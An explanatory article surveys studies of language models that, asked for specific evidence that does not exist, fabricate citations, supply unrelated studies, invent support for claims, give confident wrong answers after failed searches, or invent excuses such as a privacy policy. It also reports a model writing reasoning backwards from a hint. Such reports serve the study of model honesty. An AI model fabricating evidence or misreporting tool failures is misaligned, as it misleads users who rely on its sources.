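# When language models substitute reasoning for the evidence a user asked for

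## What it means to ask for evidence and receive an argument

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of writing to generate text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Many people use chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find out what research has established. Some users make an evidence-restricted request, which limits the answer to a stated kind of support, such as empirical studies, randomized trials or the documents supplied with the question. When no qualifying study exists, or the model's search finds none, the model can report that, or it can offer something else in place of the evidence, which is called substitution. A reader who asked for trials and received an argument may well believe that trials support the conclusion.

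### One request and six replies

This example is invented. A school administrator types, "Cite only randomized trials on whether classroom humidifiers improve pupils' spelling scores." Suppose nobody has run such a trial. The administrator might get any of these replies.

| Reply | What the administrator reads | Does it meet the request? |
|---|---|---|
| Null report | No randomized trial turned up; the databases, search terms and date of the search follow | Yes |
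| Fabricated citation | Authors, year and journal for a humidifier trial that does not exist | No, and looking up the title exposes it |
| Real study of a different question | A genuine trial of classroom ventilation and arithmetic, offered as the answer | No, though the reference checks out |
| Remembered claim carrying a citation | "Humid air raises test scores", with a real article on indoor air attached that reports no such result | No, and only reading the article reveals it |
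| Unlabeled argument | Dry air irritates the eyes, irritated pupils concentrate less, so humidifiers help | No, though it can pass for a summary of research |
| Labeled argument | The same reasoning, after a plain statement that no trial turned up | In part |

The remembered claim might be true, and some other article might even support it. The fault is that the model produced the claim from training and attached the article afterwards, which is a separate problem from whether a source agrees with the claim.

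Whether a labeled argument is acceptable is debatable. It doesn't mislead, but the administrator wrote "only", and if the model reports in one line that it found no evidence and then reasons for four paragraphs, most of its response is what the request excluded. A brief offer to set out the reasoning would respect the restriction better.

### Memory, retrieval and the choice to answer

A model can write all six replies without opening a source. Training stores many facts in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Researchers call this parametric knowledge; a plainer term is model memory. Answering from it alone is called closed-book answering, and it can work rather well. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites an early test in which the model BERT-large had the right answer among its top ten guesses 57.1% of the time, against 63.5% for DrQA, a system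 that looked up text.

With retrieval, software runs a search and adds the resulting passages to the model's input before the model answers. A search agent is a model that issues the queries itself, reads the results and decides whether to search again or answer. Even with retrieval, the model draws on both the passages and its parameters to predict its answer, so it can still produce an answer from its parameters when the passages don't contain one.

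Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes part of the mechanism that determines whether one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, answers a question or says it has too little information. A circuit that leads the model to say it has too little information is active by default. When a question concerns something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" feature suppresses that circuit and the model answers. The model declined to answer when asked about an unknown "Michael Batkin", but when the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, it said that Batkin plays chess. The same error happens without intervention when the model recognizes a name but has no facts about it. A similar error could occur when a topic is well studied but one particular trial is missing, although Anthropic's example concerned people, not bodies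 of research.

Abstention means declining to answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a spectrum that includes partial forms, such as saying that one cannot answer and then guessing anyway. It classes ignoring or reframing the question as a failure to follow instructions, so the ventilation study is not abstention under that definition. Similarly, *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built on unanswerable questions, does not count a model as abstaining if it answers the question as written without sufficient caveats. A null report does answer the request, because it gives the result of a search, whereas a bare "I don't know" leaves the administrator unsure whether anyone looked.

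Models often answer even when their internal signals point toward abstaining. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on three question sets, one of which included multi-step questions with a supporting document removed. Before the model wrote anything, they computed a margin,

Δ = z(commit) − z(abstain),

where z(commit) is the model's highest score for any word fragment that would begin an answer, and z(abstain) its highest score for one that would begin an expression like "I don't know". A margin of zero or more means that the model is about to answer. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance in all 30 pairings of model and question set. Even so, on average 27% of the unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more, with model averages from 11% to 41%. Nguyen and colleagues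 conclude that the failure is one of control and not of knowledge. These are small models, and the percentages need not carry over to the largest ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the readiness to guess to training and grading that reward it.

A user can spot a model's guesses by how confident it sounds only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models from 2024 and 2025 were overconfident by nine points on average: their stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were correct. They were more overconfident on difficult questions. For example, when asked to predict a person's age at death to within a year, the models gave themselves a 34.2% chance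 of being right on average, when the true probability was 9.6%. On easy tests, many of them were underconfident.

Later models show the same weakness on hard material. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. Its mean estimate was 0.617, but its success rate was 0.103. Letting the model choose the conjectures probably widened the gap, since it was more likely to select those whose odds it overestimated. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models from six laboratories and found that 120 of 167 wrong answers in the buried-evidence condition came with stated confidence above 80%. Results were better in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), where two of 15 models beat the human tester's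 calibration score, though the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Still, a confident tone is a poor guide to whether a claim is backed by a trial.

### No study exists, or no search found one

The humidifier example assumes that no trial exists. A search agent can never observe this, only that its own queries returned nothing suitable. A null report that claims more than this may be a false null, meaning that qualifying evidence exists despite the report.

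The risk is considerable because searches miss many relevant studies. *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search* compared Elicit, an AI tool for finding papers, with four systematic reviews on glaucoma. (A systematic review gathers the research on a question through a documented search.) Elicit found 15 of the 30 studies included in the first review, 2 of 32 in the second, 6 of 14 in the third and 3 of 30 in the fourth, for a total of 26 of 106. The results also depended on wording. When the researchers entered the first review's topic as a formal query with AND and OR, Elicit found none of its 30 studies.

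Search agents have done no better on broad topics. *TaxoBench* (2026) compared the papers that seven agents retrieved with those that experts had cited. The best agent found 20.92% of the expert-cited papers, and the best of three newer agents tested later found 25.14%. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), about half the relevant papers appeared in none of the searches an agent made. These figures may overstate the problem somewhat. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) points out that experts' reference lists also contain software credits and foundational papers, so not every missed item is a missed finding. Human searches also miss studies. In all four case studies of *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Elicit found eligible studies that the original reviewers had not included.

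A little arithmetic shows how much an empty search is worth. Let p be the probability, before searching, that no trial exists, and suppose that otherwise exactly one does. Let r be the chance that the search would find it. After an empty search, the probability that no trial exists is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

If the probability that no trial exists starts at 50%, an empty search with r = 0.25 raises it to only 57%, while one with r = 0.9 raises it to 91%. The 0.25 is only a rough stand-in, because it measures recall over a whole field rather than the chance of finding one narrow trial. Still, the evidence behind the sentence "no trials exist" can be much stronger or weaker depending on the search. This is one reason systematic reviewers record where and how they looked when a search finds nothing.

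### Three meanings of "no evidence"

Suppose the model replies, "There is no evidence that humidifiers improve spelling." This could mean one of three things. The search may have found no studies. Studies may exist but be inconclusive, with results compatible with both a useful benefit and no benefit. Or studies large enough to detect a worthwhile benefit may have found none. The administrator has a research finding against buying humidifiers only in the last case.

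In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, the statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) gave the standard warning against confusing the two. They were mainly concerned with "negative" trials, whose results fall short of statistical significance. One example compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, for bleeding from swollen veins. The trial enrolled 100 patients although a calculation had called for 1,800, so it had a 5% chance of reaching significance even if there was a clinically important difference. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their confidence interval allowed for cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

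Inconclusive studies can also hide a benefit. Altman and Bland cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, only five of which reached statistical significance. Pooling the trials showed a 22% reduction in mortality, but the weak individual results had long delayed recognition of the treatment. If a model had read a handful of those trials and reported "no evidence of benefit", it would have misled its user, even though the description was accurate enough for each trial.

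Showing that something has no effect takes a different kind of analysis. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that a conventional significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. One alternative is an equivalence test, in which the researcher sets the smallest difference that would matter and then checks whether the data rule out differences that large. Another is a Bayes factor, which compares how well "no effect" and "some effect" predict the data.

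Altman and Bland advise anyone told that there is no evidence that A causes B to ask first whether there is any information at all. The same advice applies to a chatbot's reply. A search that finds no humidifier trials is weak evidence that nobody has run one, and hardly evidence at all about whether humidifiers work.

### Why a user might rule out argument

Doctors have often found that, when no trial exists, a sensible argument is no better than nothing. Evidence-based medicine, the movement to ground treatment decisions in clinical research, ranks argument very low. *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy* (Clarke, Gillies and colleagues, 2013) reproduces the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's 2011 table, which places systematic reviews of randomized trials at level 1 for questions about treatment benefits and "mechanism-based reasoning" at level 5, the lowest. GRADE, another grading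 scheme, starts randomized trials at "high", observational studies at "low" and everything else at "very low".

*Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick, 2011) defines mechanistic reasoning as a chain of inferences that links an intervention to an outcome patients care about, through the mechanisms in between. The argument from dry air to poor spelling has the same form. Howick sees two problems with such chains: the mechanisms are hard to identify in full, and it is hard to predict how they will behave under intervention. For example, 67 drugs are known to sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat. By some estimates, drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, which were expected to save lives, killed more people each year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War. The clinical pharmacologist Jeffrey Aronson gives the example of Benjamin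 Spock, who advised parents to put babies to sleep face down because he reasoned that babies lying on their backs might inhale vomit. Parents followed the advice until studies showed that babies should sleep on their backs.

These arguments are dangerous partly because they read so well. *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* (Jones, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) quotes the philosopher Miriam Solomon's observation that accounts of mechanisms often give "an illusion of a complete, often linear, narrative". Fluent prose from a language model seems likely to strengthen that illusion.

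Some philosophers of medicine nevertheless think that the ranking undervalues mechanisms. Clarke and colleagues argue that establishing a cause normally requires both a correlation and a mechanism that can account for it. A trial alone can mislead. One randomized trial found that patients had shorter hospital stays if someone prayed for them years after they were admitted, but hardly anyone concludes that prayer can change the past. Knowledge of mechanisms also helps researchers design trials and judge whether a result will hold in another population.

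Howick replies that one can reject the prayer trial for its own weaknesses, including tiny effects and no reduction in deaths. Howick also points out that doctors used aspirin for a century before anyone identified how it relieves pain. But Howick accepts that mechanistic reasoning can suffice when researchers have established the whole causal chain and allowed for its complexity and randomness. For example, large goiters obstruct the airway, and radiotherapy shrinks goiters and is generally safe, so radiotherapy should ease breathing. A later trial confirmed that it does.

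Critics still dispute the pluralist position, pointing to aducanumab, a drug that won accelerated approval in the United States largely on mechanistic evidence and was later abandoned. Jones and colleagues answer that mechanistic studies come in many designs, including randomized trials, and that reviewers can check each for bias as they would any other study. They argue that requiring evidence of both correlation and mechanism sets a stricter standard for calling a treatment effective.

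However, Jones and colleagues want to place trials alongside a body of studies that a reviewer can inspect. An argument that a model composes after an empty search may not rest on any study. Howick holds that even a true description of mechanisms is not yet evidence, because someone must still show what happens to each mechanism under the intervention. Anthropic found that Claude, when given a hint about the answer to a hard calculation, sometimes worked backwards from the hint to produce steps that led to it. A smooth argument gives the reader no reason to believe its conclusion if the model would have argued just as smoothly for the opposite one.

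So the administrator can think mechanisms are important and still have good reason to write "only randomized trials", though that restriction would have excluded the sound reasoning about goiters. A user who receives a null report can decide to lift the restriction and ask for studies of humidity and concentration, but won't know to consider this if the model gives an unlabeled argument instead.

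## Requests that demand citations or a set number of items

A request for "only randomized trials" limits the kind of evidence but not the amount. Many requests also set an amount, such as five studies or a reference for every claim. A model can always meet such a quota because it can generate another item whether or not the evidence exists.

### Support for bicameralism in a letter from 659

Sanaei and Rajabzadeh (2025), in *Depth and Autonomy*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a seventh-century letter and asked for evidence that it advocates bicameralism, the division of a legislature into two chambers. In the letter, Ali ibn Abi Talib instructs Malik al-Ashtar, the new governor of Egypt, on how to rule. The letter covers judges, taxes, markets and consultation with advisers, but not legislative chambers, so the correct answer was that it contains no such evidence.

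The researchers varied whether the prompt requested 0 to 10 items or 1 to 10 items, and whether it included the sentence "Or, you can say: 'There is no evidence for that!'" They ran each of the four combinations 50 times and counted the pieces of evidence that GPT-5 returned.

| Items requested | Mean number returned, without the sentence | Mean number returned, with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 5.26 | 0.00 |
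| 1 to 10 | 7.36 | 0.16 |

The 0.16 comes from a single run that returned eight items. The other 49 runs returned none, even though the prompt required at least one.

Allowing zero items was not enough, since GPT-5 still returned about five. This is likely because the rest of the prompt asks the model to extract items, so an empty list looks like a failure to do the task. The added sentence makes "no evidence" an explicit option and supplies the wording. This mattered more than the range of items requested. GPT-5 almost always abstained when given this option, even if the range excluded zero, but usually didn't return an empty list when the range merely included zero. Sanaei and Rajabzadeh conclude that tight limits on a model's output don't help unless they include an explicit option to abstain.

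The models may have detected that the task was impossible or anachronistic. The researchers tested four leading models, and all of them produced evidence. Some displayed their reasoning, which showed signs that they had registered the problem before they complied. This fits the finding of Nguyen and colleagues that models often begin an answer even when their internal signals separate answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well.

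Sanaei and Rajabzadeh did not score the validity of the items, because any item would have been wrong. They report only that the items they saw were irrelevant and relied on twisted logic. The means therefore measure how much GPT-5 supplied, not how convincing it was. Some items might persuade a hurried reader, such as a passage on consulting advisers stretched into a case for an upper house, while others might persuade no one.

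A more serious gap in the experiment, which appears in an early conference draft, is that it used one letter and one question, with no comparison letter that does support bicameralism. The sentence about "no evidence" might work partly as a hint, and a model that follows the hint too readily would report no evidence even when the letter contains some. This design can't measure how often that would happen.

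### Asking for at least two citations

A larger experiment included questions that do have answers. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested models of 8 to 72 billion parameters on 900 questions about US federal case law, science and medicine. A third of the questions had a well-known work to cite, a third had an obscure one and a third had none. Each model received each question in four versions: on its own, with a request for at least two academic citations, with a request for at least three substantial paragraphs, and with an instruction to admit uncertainty about a source instead of guessing.

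Among models that had gone through the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, 34% of replies to the bare question contained at least one fabricated citation. The request for two citations raised this to 74%. The request for three paragraphs raised it to only 45%, so most of the increase came from asking for citations and not from asking for a longer answer. (Three of the four models tested before that further training fabricated less when asked for citations, which bears on why training favors compliance.)

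Two features of the measurement inflate the effect somewhat. A reply counted as fabricated if any one of its citations was fake, so a reply with more citations had more chances to fail. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations, the effect shrank considerably but remained. The figures also depend on a language model that searched the web for each doubtful reference and sometimes misclassified real works as fake. Under the originally planned checking procedure, which left more citations unexamined, the rise was from 32% to 57%.

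These rates are also averages over all three kinds of question. Only the questions with nothing to cite resemble the humidifier example, so the effect on a request like the administrator's could be larger or smaller.

The instruction to admit uncertainty reduced the share of replies containing any citation from 67.7% to 31.9%. This drop was much smaller than in the bicameralism experiment, but two-thirds of the questions had a real work to cite, so a drop to zero would have been a failure. Some of the lost citations may well have been good ones. Naboulsi never combined the instruction with the demand for two citations, so the experiment doesn't show which one a model would follow if a user wrote both.

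### Reference lists that follow every rule

Researchers often add further conditions to their requests, such as a range of publication years. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, tested several such conditions on 144 questions of the form "What evidence supports...", spread evenly over six groups of disciplines. Four models answered each question with a paragraph and a reference list. The models were older and worked without access to outside sources, so the differences between prompts are more informative than the hallucination rates themselves, which don't apply to a current assistant with a search tool.

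There were five prompts:

- The baseline prompt requested exactly five citations.
- The date-window prompt requested five citations published within stated years.
- The survey prompt requested a review of three or four approaches to the subject, with eight citations.
- The non-disclosure prompt requested five citations and told the model not to claim access to memorized training documents, as the policy of a commercial writing assistant might.
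- The combined prompt imposed all three conditions and requested eight citations.

The replies contained 17,443 citations. A program looked up each one in Crossref and Semantic Scholar, two databases of scholarly work, and scored its resemblance to the records it found:

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

Here t is the similarity of the titles, a is the overlap in authors' surnames, y is the agreement of the years (1 if exact, 0.5 if one year off, otherwise 0) and v is the similarity of the journal or conference names. A citation counted as existing if it scored 0.85 or more, as fabricated if it scored below 0.60 or had no matching record, and as unresolved otherwise. A citation can therefore count as existing even if it has the wrong journal and a year that is off by one, because the right title and authors bring its score to 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.075 = 0.875.

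The table gives the share of citations that counted as existing.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5-14B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.381 | 0.235 | 0.090 | 0.068 |
| Date window | 0.119 | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| Survey | 0.475 | 0.203 | 0.020 | 0.038 |
| Non-disclosure | 0.349 | 0.175 | 0.078 | 0.045 |
| Combined | 0.106 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.008 |

The date window reduced the share of citations that existed more than any other single condition did. Claude Sonnet's share fell from 0.381 to 0.119, and GPT-4o's fell to almost zero. However, the models still supplied about five references per question, and at most 2.6% of any model's references were dated outside the window. A user who checked only that the list had five entries from the right years would have found very little wrong with it.

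The date window may have done harm because it covered recent years, rather than because it limited the dates. Every window ended in 2025 and the median window covered five years, so the prompt steered the models toward recent papers, which they recall least well. A window from 1990 to 2000 might have done less harm, but most users set a date range because they want recent work.

A larger quota did not hurt every model. Claude Sonnet did better when the survey prompt asked for eight citations than when the baseline prompt asked for five, while Qwen did much worse. Zhao, Tang and Qian suggest that Claude Sonnet had enough real references in memory. The survey prompt also changed the form of the answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the quota. Still, it seems plausible that a quota becomes dangerous once it exceeds the number of real references the model remembers, which means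 that asking for even one trial is asking for too many when none exist.

These figures probably understate fabrication. When Zhao, Tang and Qian checked 100 citations by hand, 16 of the 35 that the program had left unresolved were fabricated and only four were real. Unresolved citations made up 36% to 61% of the total, depending on the model and prompt. The fakes were often hard to spot because their titles nearly paraphrased those of real papers or their author lists combined real surnames from the field. The researchers did not check whether the existing papers supported the claims, so even a reference that passed might not have supported anything in the paragraph that cited it.

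Newer models fabricate less, but still do it often without a search tool. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it. Across all 26 models, 55.4% of responses were fabrications, compared with 35.3% for the five models released in 2026.

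When asked for one reference, a model can fall short only by declining to give it. Claude Opus 4.8 declined in 52.1% of its responses and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 14.9%, but every other model declined in less than 3%. Claude Opus 4.8 therefore had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2% of all responses, although 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. A suitable paper may not have existed for every passage, because 50 of the 69 passages contained a fabricated reference when they were first published. Even when a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it listed the authors correctly only about half the time. When it got them wrong, it typically gave the correct first author and invented the others.

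*Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) examined 36 academic-style documents that Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot wrote under different citation rules. Stricter rules coincided with more invalid or inconsistent references, while unconstrained prompts more often led to unsupported conceptual claims. The sample is too small for precise rates, with only about nine documents per system, but the results suggest that relaxing the rules can change the type of substitution without preventing it. That may be worse for the user, because an unsupported claim is harder to check than a suspicious title, which anyone can look up.

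### Familiar topics and reasoning modes

Fabrication rates vary greatly between studies, and researchers have offered two main explanations. One is that models fabricate more citations on topics that appear less often in their training data. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* by having GPT-4o write literature reviews on three mental disorders. Depression has a very large literature, binge eating disorder a moderate one and body dysmorphic disorder a small one. For each disorder, the model wrote a general review and a review of digital treatments, and each prompt demanded at least 20 citations.

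| Disorder | Fabricated citations, general review | Fabricated citations, specialized review | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 | 3 of 33 | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 | 11 of 24 | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 | 4 of 17 | 29% |

GPT-4o fabricated citations far less often for depression than for binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, which are less familiar. Asking for a specialized review had no consistent effect. Fabrication was much higher in the specialized review of binge eating disorder but somewhat lower in the one on body dysmorphic disorder. The model also gave only 17 of the 20 citations demanded in the specialized review of body dysmorphic disorder, so a model doesn't always fill a quota.

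The 176 citations are weaker evidence than their number might suggest, because Linardon and colleagues generated one review per prompt and citations within a single review are unlikely to be independent. Other findings point the same way. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites Niimi (2025), which showed that models reproduce references more accurately the more often other papers have cited them. In the niche specialty of neurocritical care, *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* found that fabrications, including nonexistent randomized trials, made up 27% of GPT's references and 50% of Grok's.

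The other explanation is that the tool's settings matter more than the topic. For *Configuration over Content*, a poster for the ISPOR Europe health research conference in November 2026, Campbell, Kallmes and Cichewicz had one commercial model write reviews on the prevalence of type 2 diabetes in a whole national population, in South Asian women, and in a narrow age band of South Asian women. They ran the questions with the model's reasoning mode on and off, with and without web search, and on the free version of the product. The model fabricated 1 of 71 references with reasoning on, 21 of 54 with it off, and 5 of 27 on the free version. Narrower questions did not produce more fabrication, and web search did not reduce it when reasoning was off.

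These results conflict less than they seem to, and both explanations could easily be right. Type 2 diabetes is among the most studied of all diseases, so a model may know the material well even when the question is narrow. Linardon and colleagues also didn't find consistently worse results for narrow questions. They used a single model with fixed settings, so their study couldn't have detected an effect of configuration.

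The gap between 1 in 71 and 21 in 54 is too large to dismiss, but it comes from a handful of reviews by one unnamed model. Campbell and colleagues also work for Nested Knowledge, which makes literature review software, and their conclusion recommends purpose-built tools. Results from other models suggest that reasoning does not guarantee accuracy. GPT-5 was using its reasoning mode when it found support for bicameralism, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fabricated 33.6% of the time in the test by Topaz and colleagues.

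The quota may explain some of this difference. Campbell and colleagues let the model decide how many references to give, and it kept its lists short. The prompts for bicameralism and for the missing biomedical references asked for items the model might not have had. Reasoning may help a model leave out doubtful references when it is free to do so, but help much less when the user insists on a number. This is a guess, because none of these experiments varied reasoning and the quota together.

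### How many invented references reach print

Some of these references end up in the scientific literature. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They estimated that the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. Their data end in August 2025, so the estimate assumes that the trend continued through December.

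The researchers could fail to find a real reference because some works are missing from databases and software often garbles titles. They therefore measured the share of unmatched references before chatbots came into wide use, treated it as the normal error rate and attributed only the later excess to language models. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. It was spread thinly over many papers, which suggests that authors more often accept an occasional bad reference from a model than submit wholly invented lists.

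Automated checks raise many false alarms, so counts of fabricated citations must be corrected for them. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. A second audit, which took the references from the papers' source files instead of PDFs, found only 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, or 0.14%. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checking tools on 104 references. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of the 33 bad references but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones.

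Badalova and Mayr also compare the large audit with one in *The Lancet*, which checked individual references and found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers containing a fabricated citation rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. Language models are the most likely main cause, given the timing of the increase and its concentration in fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing. But neither audit proves that a language model produced any particular citation, since paper mills and dishonest authors also invent references.

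These audits count citations in published papers, not in models' replies to requests for evidence. A fake enters the count only if a model generates it, an author keeps it and everyone who screens the paper misses it. The total number of references also includes millions that people found without a model. The 0.27% in PubMed Central is therefore compatible with the 35.3% that Topaz and colleagues measured in the newest models they tested, and the lower figure can't be used to estimate the chance that a trial named by a chatbot exists.

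## What models do when the search finds nothing

Most of the models in the citation experiments answered from memory alone. A model with a search tool can look for a randomized trial, but the search rarely shows whether one exists, because an ordinary search tool returns results even when none of them answers the question.

### How a search tool hides a miss

A typical search tool scores each passage in a stored collection, called an index, by how well it matches the query, then returns the few with the highest scores. It doesn't check whether even the best match is good enough. If the administrator's model searches for trials of classroom humidifiers and none exists, it might receive a trial of classroom ventilation, a study of spelling lessons and a guide to humidifier maintenance. These arrive in the same format and number as three relevant trials would.

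Setting a minimum score is difficult because scores are hard to compare between queries. BM25, a widely used scoring formula, adds up points for each query word that a passage contains. An irrelevant passage can therefore score higher on a long query than a perfect match does on a short one.

Models are more likely to respond dishonestly when a tool fails without reporting an error. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash by asking for values held in fictional company systems, such as an account balance, and giving it a tool that never returned a usable value. A response counted as dishonest if it asserted a value anyway, or withheld the value for an invented reason such as a privacy policy. With a prompt like those in commercial products, no response was dishonest when the tool returned an error or a timeout. When the tool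 returned the status "ok" without a usable value, the rate ranged from 3.5% for data that was cut off to 45.3% for a redacted value. The rate was 8.1% for an empty result marked "ok", which is the failure most like a search that finds nothing. These percentages come from one older model and 86 questions per type of failure, so the contrast between reported and unreported failures is more reliable than the exact rates.

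OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training in which the company disabled tools or made them return error codes, then rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task. In tests with broken browsing tools, GPT-5's reasoning version gave deceptive responses 11% of the time, compared with 61% for its predecessor, o3. It is unclear how much this training helps when a search tool works but finds nothing relevant, because the tool then returns no error.

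### Recognizing useless results without stopping

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice when a search fails, using a search tool that in some runs returned only paragraphs about unrelated questions. After each result, a copy of the agent labeled it useful or useless, and the label was kept out of the main conversation. The agents labeled 97% to 100% of the unrelated results useless. Even so, after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped to answer on at most 7% of the questions and otherwise kept searching until their eight actions ran out.

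Unrelated paragraphs are easy to dismiss. When the search returned the right articles with the supporting facts removed, the agents labeled 76% to 97% of them useless. Real searches often return relevant articles like these that lack the needed facts, which is how agents come to use a related study in place of a missing one.

Access to a search tool can make models less likely to decline. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HopRefusalBench*, gave ten models 889 multi-step questions that have no answer because the fact is unknown, a premise is false or a necessary detail is missing. Nine of the ten models declined for the right reason less often with a search tool that returned the top three documents than without search. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 39.6% to 26.8%, and the best model with search reached only 42.9%. The questions about unknown facts are the most similar to a request for a trial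 that nobody has run, and models correctly declined those only 11.0% to 27.4% of the time.

Eight of the ten models gave fewer invented answers with search than without it, but many runs used up all eight searches and ended with no answer. GPT-5.4, by contrast, almost never ran out of searches, and it answered 72.7% of the questions as if they were sound. The experiment doesn't show what the other models would have written if they had been forced to reply, as a commercial assistant would be.

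### Deleting the answers from the index

If agents rarely act on a miss they have to infer, they might do better when the search tool reports it. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested this in *Search Engines Never Say No*, using 557 questions with known answers. Of these, 257 came from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, and 300 from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two Wikipedia articles. The agents searched an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

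Each agent got every question twice, once with the index intact and once with a filter that deleted every passage from the articles that answered the question, along with any other passage that contained the answer's wording. The search tool still returned a full list of results, so agents couldn't detect the deletion from a shorter list. Chandradevan and colleagues scanned all 266,969 passages that the agents saw in the filtered runs and found none that contained the answer. An agent that answered correctly in those runs must therefore have used memory or guessed.

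The tool could return a refusal instead of passages. This was a short message that it had found nothing reliable. The researchers knew which questions no longer had answers available, so they could trigger a refusal for exactly those. The tool's description didn't warn the agents that this might happen. The main version of the message read "No reliable results were found for this query" and added that the index might not contain the information.

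A separate condition left the tool unchanged and added one sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The sentence required the agent to answer "unknown" rather than guess if the search results contained no supporting evidence. This condition is the closest to an evidence-restricted request because it makes the answer depend on what the search found rather than on what the model remembers. The two still differ, because a model may give more weight to a developer's system prompt than to a user's message, and a bare "unknown" gives less information than a null report.

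The table shows how often each agent abstained on the unanswerable questions, averaged over the two collections.

| Agent | Ordinary tool | Ordinary tool with the added instruction | Tool that explains its refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | not tested | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% |
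| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | not tested | 1% |

For the two Qwen models and Claude Haiku 4.5, the explained refusal raised average abstention from 24.4% to 83.7%, and wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. The system-prompt instruction raised abstention only to 32.3%. The instruction had the larger effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the strongest models in the test, raising their abstention from 1.4% to 17.3%, while the refusal raised it to 3.2%.

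Each agent that received the instruction abstained, on average, on fewer than half of the unanswerable questions. Telling a model to "only cite evidence you find" is therefore unlikely to have much effect on its own.

The standard system prompt already told the agents to end with "unknown" if they could not answer. In the bicameralism experiment, an explicit option to report no evidence nearly eliminated the invented support, but a similar option did little here. One difference is that GPT-5 was given the whole letter, whereas these agents saw passages that looked like the results of a successful search. With the ordinary tool, 65% of the wrong answers contained words copied from an irrelevant passage.

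After an explained refusal, Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained on 80.3% of the HotpotQA questions but only 34.2% of those from Natural Questions, a large difference that the averages hide. The near-perfect results for the Qwen models may depend on their settings, because Chandradevan and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning mode. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which had no refusal messages, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 11% of questions with a failing source when reasoning was off and on 97% when it was on.

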